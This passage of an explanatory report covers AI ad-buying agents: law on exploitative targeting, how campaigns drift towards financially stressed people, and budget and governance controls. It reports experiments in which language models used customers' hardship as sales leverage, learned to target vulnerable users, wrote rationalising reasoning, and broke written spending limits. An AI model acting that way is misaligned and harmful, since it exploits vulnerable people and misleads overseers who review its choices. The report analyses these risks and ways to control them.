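| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 26(3) and 28(2) | Profiling-based ads on online platforms that use sensitive data or go to minors | No, but the platform must be reasonably certain that the user is a minor |
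| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Practices likely to distort consumers' decisions | No, but the vulnerability must be foreseeable |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Unfair commercial practices | No, with a similar foreseeability test |
| FCA's Consumer Duty | Foreseeable harm to customers of financial firms | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive practices | No |
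| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Discrimination in lending | Disputed |
| US Fair Housing Act | Discrimination in housing, including ads | No, under Supreme Court precedent |

### The AI Act and people in debt

Article 5(1)(b) comes closest to describing the failure in the furniture campaign. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The prohibition applies only when four conditions are all met. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must have the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

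The Commission published guidelines interpreting the ban two days after it took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the article means (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), but they are the best indication of how regulators will read it.

According to the European Commission, a "specific" situation is mainly a stable one, such as extreme poverty, but passing situations such as temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may also count. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely whatever their income. In an advertising example from the Commission's guidelines, an algorithm targets ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation, exploiting their possible despair and causing them significant financial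 harm.

A problem gambler is less clearly covered. The person might qualify because gambling has left them over-indebted, or possibly because of a disability. Otherwise the separate ban in Article 5(1)(a) could apply, but only if the technique itself is subliminal, manipulative or deceptive. An ordinary free-bet offer may be none of those.

No human has to intend the distortion. But the guidelines make an exception for some accidental effects, which could matter a great deal for buying agents. A system that disproportionately affects disadvantaged people because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them, since it doesn't specifically target them. The passage is awkwardly worded, but it seems to treat using a close proxy, such as a postcode, as targeting. The exception also doesn't apply if a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against such people and is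 likely to cause them significant harm, and does nothing to correct it.

This could tempt the retailer to avoid finding out who sees its ads, but ignorance would be a poor defence. When judging whether a system was likely to cause harm, the Commission would also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. A retailer that sells on credit can easily foresee that some buyers will be unable to pay.

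Another passage in the guidelines leaves a larger gap, because it exempts from the ban any targeting based on wide-ranging variables that have little connection to a vulnerable group, such as a person's phone model, the size of their city or how often they travel. Each variable reveals little by itself, but a machine-learning system can combine dozens of them and might identify people in debt quite accurately. A regulator could argue that the combination is itself a proxy, while an advertiser would reply that each variable is harmless, and the guidelines don't resolve the question.

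The requirement of significant harm excludes many other cases. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and small harms can add up. An overpriced cushion wouldn't qualify, but selling €2,000 sofas on expensive credit to thousands of households already in arrears might. Ordinary personalised advertising isn't exploitative in itself, and AI used in lending can lawfully consider a customer's economic situation if the system is designed to support vulnerable customers and benefits them. The hardship tariff should be permitted for similar reasons.

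### Why sensitive-data rules miss debt

The Digital Services Act is simpler to apply because it doesn't require proof of harm. Online platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. They also may not show profiling-based ads to users when they are reasonably certain those users are minors. The EU's Court of Justice has held, in a data protection case, that data that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly can count as sensitive, so a segment that picks out people with a gambling disorder could count as health data.

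Financial distress isn't a special category of data, so a platform can profile people as behind on their loans without breaching this rule, although general data protection law still applies. The rule also applies only to online platforms, and much of the advertising a DSP buys appears on websites and apps that aren't platforms in the legal sense.

This weakens the argument by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a data policy think tank, that new laws based on categories of vulnerability would conflict with existing safeguards. The argument is fair for age and health, its two examples, but no comparable safeguard exists for debt.

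The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers all traders and does not require significant harm. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the decisions of an average consumer. If it affects an identifiable vulnerable group in a way the trader could reasonably foresee, the test uses an average member of that group instead. Nobody has to prove that a particular person was misled or that the trader meant to mislead them.

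Debt is also hard to fit into the directive's definition of vulnerable groups, which is based on infirmity, age and credulity. Under the directive's rules on aggressive practices, however, one relevant factor is whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance that it was aware of and that was serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. An agent may infer from browsing data that someone is desperate without the retailer's staff knowing. Whether the software's inference counts as the trader's awareness is an open question, and it could decide the case.

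### UK rules and the problem gambler's consent

In April 2025, the UK replaced its version of the directive with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Under the Act, people may be vulnerable because of age, health, credulity or "the circumstances they are in", a phrase wide enough to include debt or redundancy. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

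The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, also requires financial firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help retail customers pursue their financial objectives. Firms must identify the customers a product is meant for and monitor the results, including for vulnerable groups. The FCA would expect a lender to notice and act if its agent brought in a growing share of borrowers who then defaulted. The duty covers the lender that finances the retailer's sofas if the FCA regulates that lender, but selling furniture doesn't by itself bring the retailer under the FCA.

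The advertising code forbids gambling ads that exploit the susceptibilities of vulnerable people or present betting as a solution to money worries. Online operators must also stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm. Both rules depend on the operator being able to recognise such people, and its own betting records should help.

Data protection law has proved less useful to gamblers. In the leading case, a man known as RTM sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its conduct between 2017 and 2019. He said he was addicted to gambling and that the company's cookies, profiling and marketing had led him to lose more than he otherwise would have. The High Court ruled in his favour in January 2025, as Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (2025) reported. He had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but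 the judge held that his addiction had compromised his autonomy too much for the consent to be valid.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 April 2026. According to the court's official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the person signified agreement by a statement or other clear action, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind, and whether the person was vulnerable is irrelevant.

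The court held that a firm's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem is not relevant to consent, although both the betting company and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had accepted that it could be. A person's capacity to consent still matters, according to *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case*, an account from the technology law society SCL. The judges also held that the High Court was wrong to treat the company's profiling as necessarily unlawful.

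There is a reasonable case for the objective test, because a website can record whether someone clicked "accept" but not what they were thinking. A subjective test would leave every company unsure whether it could rely on its records. Under the objective test, though, valid consent is no evidence that a campaign is fair. A buying agent could assemble an audience made up entirely of problem gamblers who had agreed to marketing.

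The litigation isn't over, because the Court of Appeal decided that the case must go back to the High Court. The law firm Lewis Silkin suggests in *Consent is objective, not subjective* (2026) that some of the judges' side remarks may allow a different line of argument against companies.

### US law and the limits of discrimination claims

The United States has no general ban on exploiting people's economic situation. Its most specific targeting rules concern discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex, age and other traits, including receipt of public assistance. The Fair Housing Act bans housing ads that express a preference based on traits such as race, disability or having children. Being in debt isn't a protected trait under either law.

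These laws can still apply when financial stress acts as a proxy. Courts have treated reverse redlining, in which lenders aim unfair loans at minority neighbourhoods, as discrimination. A lender whose agent chose an audience segment like "Urban Scramble" could face the same claim.

Such a claim is less certain to succeed without proof of intent than it used to be. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers policies with an unjustified discriminatory effect, and regulators long applied a similar test to lending. But an executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and that November the CFPB proposed removing the test from its lending rules. Federal agencies are therefore less likely to act when an agent's targeting drifts unintentionally towards a protected group.

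Unfair-practices law fits the targeting of financially stressed people better because it doesn't depend on who the victim is. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The definition doesn't require intent. The advertiser's best defence would often be that people could have ignored the ad, and the FTC would have to show why people in that situation couldn't reasonably have protected themselves.

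For loans and other consumer financial products, a 2010 federal law also prohibits "abusive" practices. These include taking unreasonable advantage of a person's inability to protect their own interests, which is close to the definition of exploitation used here. A lender can breach that standard whatever the borrower's race, age or sex. But the law wouldn't cover a betting company, and enforcement depends on a regulator or state attorney general choosing to bring a case.

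### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a mandate to tackle online profiling and other practices, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reported that the Commission's 2025 consultation had named ads that exploit people's financial challenges.

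The proposal does less about this than those statements suggest. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an analysis on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 would ban profiling-based ads that use special categories of data or go to people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, extending the existing rules for platforms to other traders. The Commission's preferred option in its own impact assessment also included a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out.

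Article 13 would ban harmful personalised pricing if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The retailer could therefore breach a specific rule by using a profile to charge an over-indebted household more for a sofa, but not by using the same profile to choose that household for the ad. Traders also wouldn't have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, so an advertiser would have little reason to check whom its agent has found.

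A less conspicuous change to the general test for vulnerable groups might matter more. It would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with disability and add any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Losing a job or falling deep into debt could then qualify under the main fairness test. At present, such misfortunes appear only in the rules on aggressive practices. The threshold is still high, so someone who is only a month late with a bill probably wouldn't meet it. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases it handles itself.

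Campaigners wanted the proposal to go further. In *Eine verpasste Chance*, a commentary for the German site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) argues that consumers remain unprotected against online tracking and the trade in their data. Such tracking and trade allow advertisers to select people under financial stress. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes several of the measures, which the Commission estimates could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, but objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group that had pushed for stronger protections.

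Parliament and the member states had not taken positions when the proposal came out, and either could restore the wider ban on exploitative ads. The new rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, so campaigns that agents book in 2027 will almost certainly still fall under the 2005 directive.

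## How campaigns drift towards vulnerable people

Targeting drift is a change in who sees a campaign that follows from optimisation and that no person chose. An agent that keeps moving money towards whatever worked last week can end up advertising loans mostly to people in debt, even if its brief never mentions debt. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Advertisers reward agents for cheap conversions. (A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a loan application.)
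2. For some products, people under financial stress convert more often than other people.
3. The data an agent may use contains proxies for stress, which are permitted traits that in practice pick out stressed people.
4. The reward doesn't count harm to the people who convert.

If all four premises are true for a campaign, advertising to stressed people produces cheaper conversions, so spending moves towards them. But each premise is false for some campaigns.

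### How a loan campaign finds people in debt

Suppose a lender tells its agent to get loan applications as cheaply as possible. Impressions cost $4 per thousand, whoever sees them. People under financial stress make up 10% of the audience, and 0.6% of the impressions they see lead to an application, compared with 0.2% for everyone else.

If the campaign reaches a representative audience, a thousand impressions bring in 0.6 applications from stressed people and 1.8 from others, or 2.4 in total. The impressions cost $4, so each application costs $1.67. If only stressed people saw the ads, a thousand impressions would bring in six applications at $0.67 each.

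The agent has data on who applied but not on who is stressed. Stressed people make up 10% of the audience but 25% of the applicants (0.6 out of 2.4). Some platforms can find people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, a group Facebook calls a lookalike audience. Suppose the agent orders one every week based on the previous week's applicants, and each new audience has exactly the same share of stressed people as those applicants.

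| Week | Stressed share of audience | Cost per application | Stressed share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.67 | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | $1.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | $1.00 | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | $0.80 | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | $0.71 | 96% |
| 6 | 96% | $0.68 | 99% |

Stressed people apply three times as often as others, so the ratio of stressed to other people in the audience triples every week. By the sixth week, an application costs just one cent more than in a campaign aimed only at stressed people. The lender's weekly report shows that costs have fallen by 59%, so the campaign appears to be performing very well.

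A real campaign would drift more slowly, because lookalike matching is imprecise and people stop responding to an ad they have seen too often. The agent might also keep testing other audiences. If half of each week's impressions went to a representative audience and half to lookalikes, each application would cost $1.15 and stressed people's share of the audience would level off at about 37%, still nearly four times their original share.

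The lender could limit the drift by capping stressed people at 15% of impressions, if it had a way to estimate who they were. Each application would then cost $1.54, slightly less than in the representative campaign but more than twice as much as when advertising only to stressed people. A manager who looked only at the cost per application would therefore want to remove the cap.

### When spending doesn't drift

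Some advertisers don't reward the agent for conversions. A furniture brand that wants people to remember its name may ask for reach, the number of different people who see an ad. An agent with that goal has less reason to target people who are likely to buy.

Demand for many products is also no higher among stressed people than among others. A household behind on its bills is no more likely than another to want running shoes, and probably less likely to pay cash for a sofa. If both groups in the loan example applied at the same rate, the applicants would have the same mix as the audience, and the loop would not shift the campaign towards stressed people. If stressed people applied less often, it would shift the campaign away from them. The argument therefore applies mainly to products that become more tempting as money runs out, such as credit and perhaps gambling. Even for these products,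 the threefold gap in the example is assumed rather than measured.

But a campaign can also drift without such a gap. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes of skewed ad delivery: the platform's predictions of relevance, different rates of engagement between groups, and competition from other advertisers. If advertisers compete harder for people with money to spend, people without it become cheaper to reach. Suppose 0.24% of impressions lead to a loan application in both groups, but a thousand impressions cost $3 for financially stressed people and $4 for everyone else. An application then costs $1.25 from a stressed person and $1.67 from anyone else, so spending moves towards stressed people.

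A third objection is that platforms restrict the data. Facebook, for example, agreed in a legal settlement to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender and some kinds of location. The remaining data can also be very inaccurate. Corpus and Koenecke cite research in which data brokers' demographic labels were less accurate than a coin flip.

An agent doesn't need an accurate label, though. Suppose 30% of the people in a "recent movers" segment are under financial stress. Applications from that segment cost $1.25 each, a quarter less than in the representative campaign. The agent therefore has a good reason to choose the segment, even though seven in ten people in it aren't under financial stress. Even missing data can act as a proxy. Google doesn't assign a gender to every user, and Corpus and Koenecke note that users without a gender label are more likely to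 have a small online footprint, which correlates with low socioeconomic status.

The best objection is that a lender loses money when borrowers default, so it has its own reasons to avoid people who can't repay. In the loan example, an application from a stressed person costs the lender $0.67 and one from anyone else costs $2.00, a difference of $1.33. If half of all applications become loans, the lender saves $2.67 per loan by reaching stressed people. If each default costs it $200, that saving disappears once stressed borrowers default on 1.3 more loans per hundred than other borrowers do. Spending might therefore drift away from people in trouble if the lender includes repayments in its agent's target.

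This works only if the agent learns about the defaults and its principal bears the loss. A broker that sells applications to lenders may get its fee whether or not the borrower repays, and late payers can still be profitable for a lender. A loan also counts as a success if the borrower repays it by falling behind on the rent.

Experiments with language models also suggest that a seller's objective affects whether it exploits customers, and that making it liable for one kind of harm does not prevent others. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models played experts who could give a customer a cheap treatment and charge for an expensive one. Under some market rules, they always intended to do this when their objective was self-interested or they were given none. An objective that included concern for others eliminated the fraud.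 A liability rule prevented inadequate treatment, but experts without that concern still overcharged when they could. Similarly, a lender that has to bear the cost of defaults might make fewer loans that go unpaid but still sell overpriced loans.

### Skewed delivery on ordinary platforms

Ad platforms were skewing who saw neutrally targeted campaigns long before buying agents existed. The experiments that established this measured skew by gender, race and age. They didn't measure financial stress, so they don't show whether campaigns also drift towards people in debt.

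For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. To test the effect of an ad's content, they ran different ads at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy. The ads faced the same competition, so any difference in who saw them had to come from Facebook's response to their content.

In the most extreme cases, job ads for the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% to 72% Black. The audience for identical ads was over 55% male on very low budgets and under 45% male on high ones, apparently because women cost more to reach.

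Ali and colleagues also made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square. When the ads targeted all US users, Facebook still showed the "male" ones to an audience that was about 60% men and the "female" ones to an audience that was about 45% men. Viewers couldn't have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would be interested. Drift can therefore start before anyone clicks, and in the loan example the first week's audience might already be skewed.

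These results don't show that every ad for a lumber job reaches mostly men. A skewed audience also isn't always unfair, since the people who saw the ad may simply be better qualified. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for this by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of the drivers for the grocery service Instacart were women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to an audience with a larger share of men. It delivered the ads unequally in all nine tests, which covered three kinds of job. LinkedIn did so in only one of nine, so skew isn't inevitable.

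In the same audit, the gender gap was smaller when the researchers asked Facebook for reach instead of conversions, but it remained statistically significant in at least two of three tests for each kind of job. An advertiser that rewards reach can therefore expect less drift, though some may remain.

Seeing too many ads for bad products is a different harm from missing a job ad, and Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*. Between November 2021 and September 2022, they recorded the Facebook ads that 132 people each saw on their computers over three months, and classified 32,587 of the ads. They counted an ad as problematic if it was deceptive, clickbait, apparently against Facebook's rules, or for a sensitive product such as gambling, weight loss or certain financial services.

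Problematic ads made up 12% of the ads participants saw on average, but exposure was very uneven, with 36 people accounting for 80% of the deceptive impressions. The problematic share was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones, after adjusting for other demographic differences. To find out whether advertisers had caused this, Ali and colleagues looked separately at ads left on the default audience of all US adults. The age gap among these ads was 7.7 points, so Facebook's delivery system must have caused at least part of it.

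The study doesn't show whether people in debt see more harmful loan ads, because it didn't measure financial stress and its category of financial ads ranged from high-interest loans to savings accounts. It also didn't check whether gambling ads reached people with gambling problems. It did find that advertisers used lookalike audiences, the tool that drives the loop in the loan example, for as many as a quarter of the ads for non-financial sensitive products such as gambling and weight loss.

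The experiment closest to a loan campaign concerns American for-profit colleges, whose students default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired three such colleges with public ones that also admitted a large share of applicants. They ran neutral ads for both to an audience that was half Black and half white. Meta, Facebook's owner, doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences split by race and region. For example, if the audience contained Black people around Raleigh and white people around Charlotte, they counted an impression in Raleigh as one shown to a Black person. They swapped the regions and repeated each test to make sure location wasn't causing the result.

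In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a higher proportion of Black users than the public college's ad did, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The gap widened when the researchers used the colleges' real ads, which showed students' faces, growing from 7 percentage points to 11 for one pair. The researchers also tested three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one of these tests, the audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the public college's.

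For-profit colleges have a history of targeting racial minorities, and Meta's delivery system learns from records of who has dealt with which organisations. A likely explanation for the skew in who sees the colleges' ads is that the system has learned from this past targeting. A college that now wanted a balanced audience could still get a skewed one. In the loan campaign, the same process takes six weeks.

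### What has changed since the early audits

The early figures no longer describe how Meta delivers every kind of ad. According to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), the 2019 experiment became a starting point for a lawsuit by the US Department of Justice. After a 2022 settlement, Meta began correcting the delivery of housing ads, and later did the same for job and credit ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the correction worked for ads declared as housing but made little difference for ads declared as credit. The credit result comes from one hair-product ad, tested on three audiences.

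The correction is also limited to demographic traits such as race and gender, so it doesn't cover debt. A loan campaign's audience could be perfectly balanced by race and gender and still be mostly people in arrears.

Skewed delivery occurs on Google Search as well as on Meta. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google Search to advertise help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but its ads from April to November 2024 consistently favoured users Google had labelled as male.

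### What a language model adds

Ordinary optimisation already moves campaigns towards vulnerable people. With a buying agent, a campaign can also drift earlier, when someone describes the audience. A model asked for "people who would welcome flexible payments" could go straight to low-income segments, because its training data includes a great deal of text about who takes out loans and why. The campaign would then start at a later stage of drift, several rows down the table.

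Some evidence suggests that stereotypes affect such matches. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested how language models judge whether an ad suits a search query. They compared queries such as "jobs for female" and "jobs for male" against the same engineering recruitment ad, and included "jobs for women" to separate the effect of gender from the effect of wording. They used GPT-4o and a smaller model that they had trained on 700,000 relevance judgements. Some of the comparisons followed common stereotypes, particularly about gender and occupation. A model could carry similar associations into matching a brief to a segment, although that is a different task.

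An agent can also change the audience by writing the ad. The studies reviewed in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that model-written messages are at least as persuasive as typical human ones, and sometimes more so when the model tailors them to the reader. In *Towards Equitable AI* (2025), a model wrote financial advertising slogans differently for different groups, using more words about empowerment for women and high-school graduates than for men and people with doctorates, and more personalised language for people with high incomes.

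Facebook has used an ad's pictures and text to help decide who sees it, so an agent that changes the wording can also change the audience. If the agent finds that "nothing to pay until spring" gets more clicks than "solid oak", it may use that line in every ad, and the platform may then show the ads to people who respond to offers of deferred payment. The agent would have moved the campaign towards people short of money without changing the audience settings.

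### Audiences without names

Until recently, most audience segments that buyers chose had a name, even if it was misleading. An audience embedding is an unnamed list of numbers that a model calculates from data about a person or an ad opportunity, so that similar people or opportunities get similar lists. Platforms already use embeddings internally. Meta's delivery correction, for example, relies on one that summarises the potential viewer.

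Since version 2.3 of AAMP, companies can also send embeddings to each other. PPC Land reports that an extension to OpenRTB adds a field for them in bid requests, the messages that describe an impression to potential buyers. A module for Prebid, software that publishers use to offer ad space to several buyers at once, supports the field on the seller's side.

Suppose the lender's software averages the embeddings of last week's applicants and bids on the impressions closest to that average. Financially stressed people are overrepresented among the applicants, so the average shifts towards them and the software buys more impressions like theirs. Nobody selects a segment called "Credit Crunched", so a list of banned segment names wouldn't prevent this. To discover the problem, the lender would have to check the people it reached against an independent measure of financial stress.

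IAB Tech Lab recognises part of this difficulty. It distinguishes between systems that find an approximate match and those that produce an audience plan people can check against a standard taxonomy of categories. AAMP 2.3 includes a tool that matches information about context to IAB's existing content categories. This should help a reviewer see that an audience reads about personal finance, for example, but it probably wouldn't show that half of those readers are in arrears.

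The practical effect may be small so far, because an embedding in a bid request is useful only if the buyer's and seller's systems both support it. A company could also use embeddings to steer ads away from people in difficulty if it had examples of whom to avoid.

### Models that treat hardship as a selling point

Customers under financial stress often reveal it in messages before it is recorded in a database, for example by asking to move a payment date or mentioning a lost job. Conventional bidding software can't use such a message until someone turns it into a data field, but a language model with access to a company's emails or chat records can infer the customer's situation directly.

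The best evidence on what models do with this information comes from customer service. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as shopping and advice assistants for fictional companies. In one scenario, an airline customer who is choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund says that money is extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When instructed to promote the voucher, it began its recommendation with "Considering how tight things are right now".

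The researchers wrote 540 such scenarios, found out which option each model preferred, then made the other option the company's goal. They also wrote two versions of each customer message, one in which money was tight and one in which it was not an issue. By comparing the two, they measured how much more often a sales goal led the model to exploit financial strain than to exploit the lack of it. They ran similar comparisons for emotional distress and other situations.

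When given a plain sales goal, the nine open models used financial strain as leverage more often than they used financial comfort, by 10.4 percentage points. This gap grew to 15.8 percentage points when the instructions promised points for success and told the model to consider what the customer wanted and feared. The newest Gemini model tested had a gap of 21.6 percentage points even with the plain goal. Models usually presented the cost as a saving or an investment. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or financial strain to support the company's goal.

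With the plain instruction, the models had a sales target and a fact about the customer, and many used the fact to pursue the target, though they were never told to exploit anyone. This is close to the step in the drift argument where the reward does not account for harm.

Some models were exceptions. GPT-5.4-mini was 6.7 points less likely to exploit financial strain than financial comfort. In one case, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it had been instructed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol hardly promoted the company's goal. Unlike bidding software, a language model can understand what hardship means, so a well-trained one might refuse to target an audience that ordinary optimisation would have chosen.

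These were single replies in invented scenarios, and other language models judged most of the replies. The customers also volunteered their problems, whereas a buying agent usually has to infer them from data about people it never talks to. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether a model would look for vulnerable people.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can teach a model to find vulnerable people. They trained small models on approval from simulated users. In a therapy setting, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving the others proper advice. The model's average behaviour across all users would barely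 have changed, so an advertiser that checks only averages for its whole audience could similarly miss a small group that its agent treats very differently.

### Explanations that make a proxy sound reasonable

Williams and colleagues also let their models reason in a private scratchpad. They didn't train the reasoning itself, but training still distorted it, so that it tended to justify whatever behaviour had earned a reward. A model can apparently produce a sincere-sounding argument for an action it takes for other reasons.

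A language model's ability to justify its choices could weaken human review of a buying agent. Bidding software that favours a segment produces only a number, so a planner may ask why the segment performs so well. A language model can supply a plausible reason along with its choice. It might write that recent movers with an interest in flexible payment "are furnishing a home and plan their budgets carefully". That description could be true of some people in the segment, and a busy planner would probably approve it. The planner would learn more from the segment's average income or its rate of missed payments.

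Asking the agent whether a segment is a proxy for hardship may help, since a capable model will often recognise one. But its answer is weak evidence if the agent also has to meet a cost target. A separate model without that target would have less reason to defend the segment.

### What nobody has tested yet

None of these studies has a buying agent choose an audience, and none documents a buying agent steering a campaign towards people in financial trouble. The lack of recorded incidents is only slightly reassuring, because agents still handle very little money and this kind of drift is hard to see from outside. Each person sees an ordinary loan ad, and only data on the whole audience would show that most of the people who saw it were in debt.

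The older cases involve people and conventional software. In 2017, for example, the Guardian reported that Facebook had told advertisers it could identify teenagers who felt "insecure" and "worthless". *The Perfect Match* (2025), an article on EU consumer and data protection law, cites this case. The case shows that a platform could offer emotional weakness as a basis for targeting, but not that software would select it without being told to.

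Researchers could easily test for this drift directly by giving several agents the same catalogue of segments, with a known share of financially stressed people in each, and asking them to sell either shoes or short-term loans. They could then feed the agents simulated results over several weeks and compare the audiences they chose with those chosen by ordinary bidding software. If the agents moved towards stressed people in the first week, before they had any results, the cause would be the model's own associations. If they moved only later, and no faster than the bidding software, the language model would have added little to the drift.

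## Controls on what an agent can spend and sign

An advertiser can tell its buying agent never to spend more than $50,000, or it can set a $50,000 cap in the platform that places the orders. The instruction works only if the model follows it. The cap works even if the model misreads the brief or acts on a seller's false claim, because the platform refuses any purchase that would exceed it. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa calls the instruction a request and the cap a control. A guardrail, like the cap, is a limit that a system outside the agent enforces.

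Advertisers have good reason to prefer guardrails, because some agents in the rule-breaking experiments broke written limits. In the portfolio test by Ling and colleagues, a few lines of code comparing each trade with the cap would have stopped the agents from exceeding it.

### Caps in the buying platform

Advertising platforms had spending caps long before people connected language models to them. In a DSP, an insertion order usually contains several line items, each with its own settings and budget. Google's *Automatic budget allocation* gives the example of an order with a budget of $500 and three line items of $200 each. With the automatic setting on, the platform divides the order's $500 among the line items, even though their budgets add up to $600. A shared cap like this could prevent the overspending in the EAIR experiment, where agents kept to their own limits but together exceeded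 the total.

Someone has to set the cap, though, because a campaign with no budget may keep running indefinitely, according to Microsoft's *Key budgeting and pacing concepts*. An agent with permission to edit budgets can also raise its own cap. A cap covers only the money that passes through the platform where it is set. If an agent signs an $80,000 guaranteed deal directly with a publisher, a $50,000 cap in the DSP may stop some of the ads from running, but the advertiser could still owe the publisher $80,000.

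Brinsa advises giving each agent a narrow job. An agent that monitors campaigns needs only read access, and one that sets them up doesn't need permission to activate them. If an agent may spend money, its permission should specify the budget it can use and the limits that apply.

A cap also treats all contracts of the same size alike. A $20,000 deal uses up $20,000 of the budget whether or not the advertiser can cancel it. AdCP and AAMP are both meant to add checks on what the agent buys and from whom.

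### How AdCP checks a purchase

AdCP's system, campaign governance, adds a governance agent that works for the advertiser but is separate from the buying agent. The advertiser might run the governance agent itself or use a service from a company that already verifies ads.

The advertiser first registers a plan by calling `sync_plans`. The plan contains the total budget, the split between channels such as video and audio, and the policies that purchases must follow. It can also require a person to review every purchase. Each change to the plan creates a new version, and each later check applies to a particular version.

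The next call, `check_governance`, happens twice. The buying agent makes the first check when it proposes a purchase, and this commits no money. The seller makes the second when it is about to execute the order, using credentials the advertiser has given it. The second check is more valuable because it can stop a buying agent that skipped or ignored the first.

The governance agent can give three answers. "Approved" allows the purchase until the approval expires. "Denied" stops it and gives reasons. "Conditions" lists changes that would make the purchase acceptable, such as a smaller budget, and the buying agent must make them and ask again. The answer can include a signed token, which the buying agent passes to the seller. A seller that verifies the signature can detect a forged approval.

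After booking, the buying agent calls `report_plan_outcome` to report the amount it committed, which reduces the balance in the plan. A fourth call, `get_plan_audit_logs`, retrieves the record of checks and spending. AdCP also calculates a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. An auditor with a copy of the plan can use the hash to confirm which version the governance agent checked.

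Suppose an advertiser registers a $50,000 plan with no policies of its own, and its agent then finds three deals.

| Event | Answer | Left in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser registers the plan | | $50,000 |
| The agent proposes a $30,000 deal | Approved | $50,000 |
| The agent books the deal and reports it | | $20,000 |
| The agent proposes a $25,000 deal | Denied | $20,000 |
| The agent proposes a $20,000 deal with no right to cancel | Approved | $20,000 |
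| The agent books that deal and reports it | | $0 |

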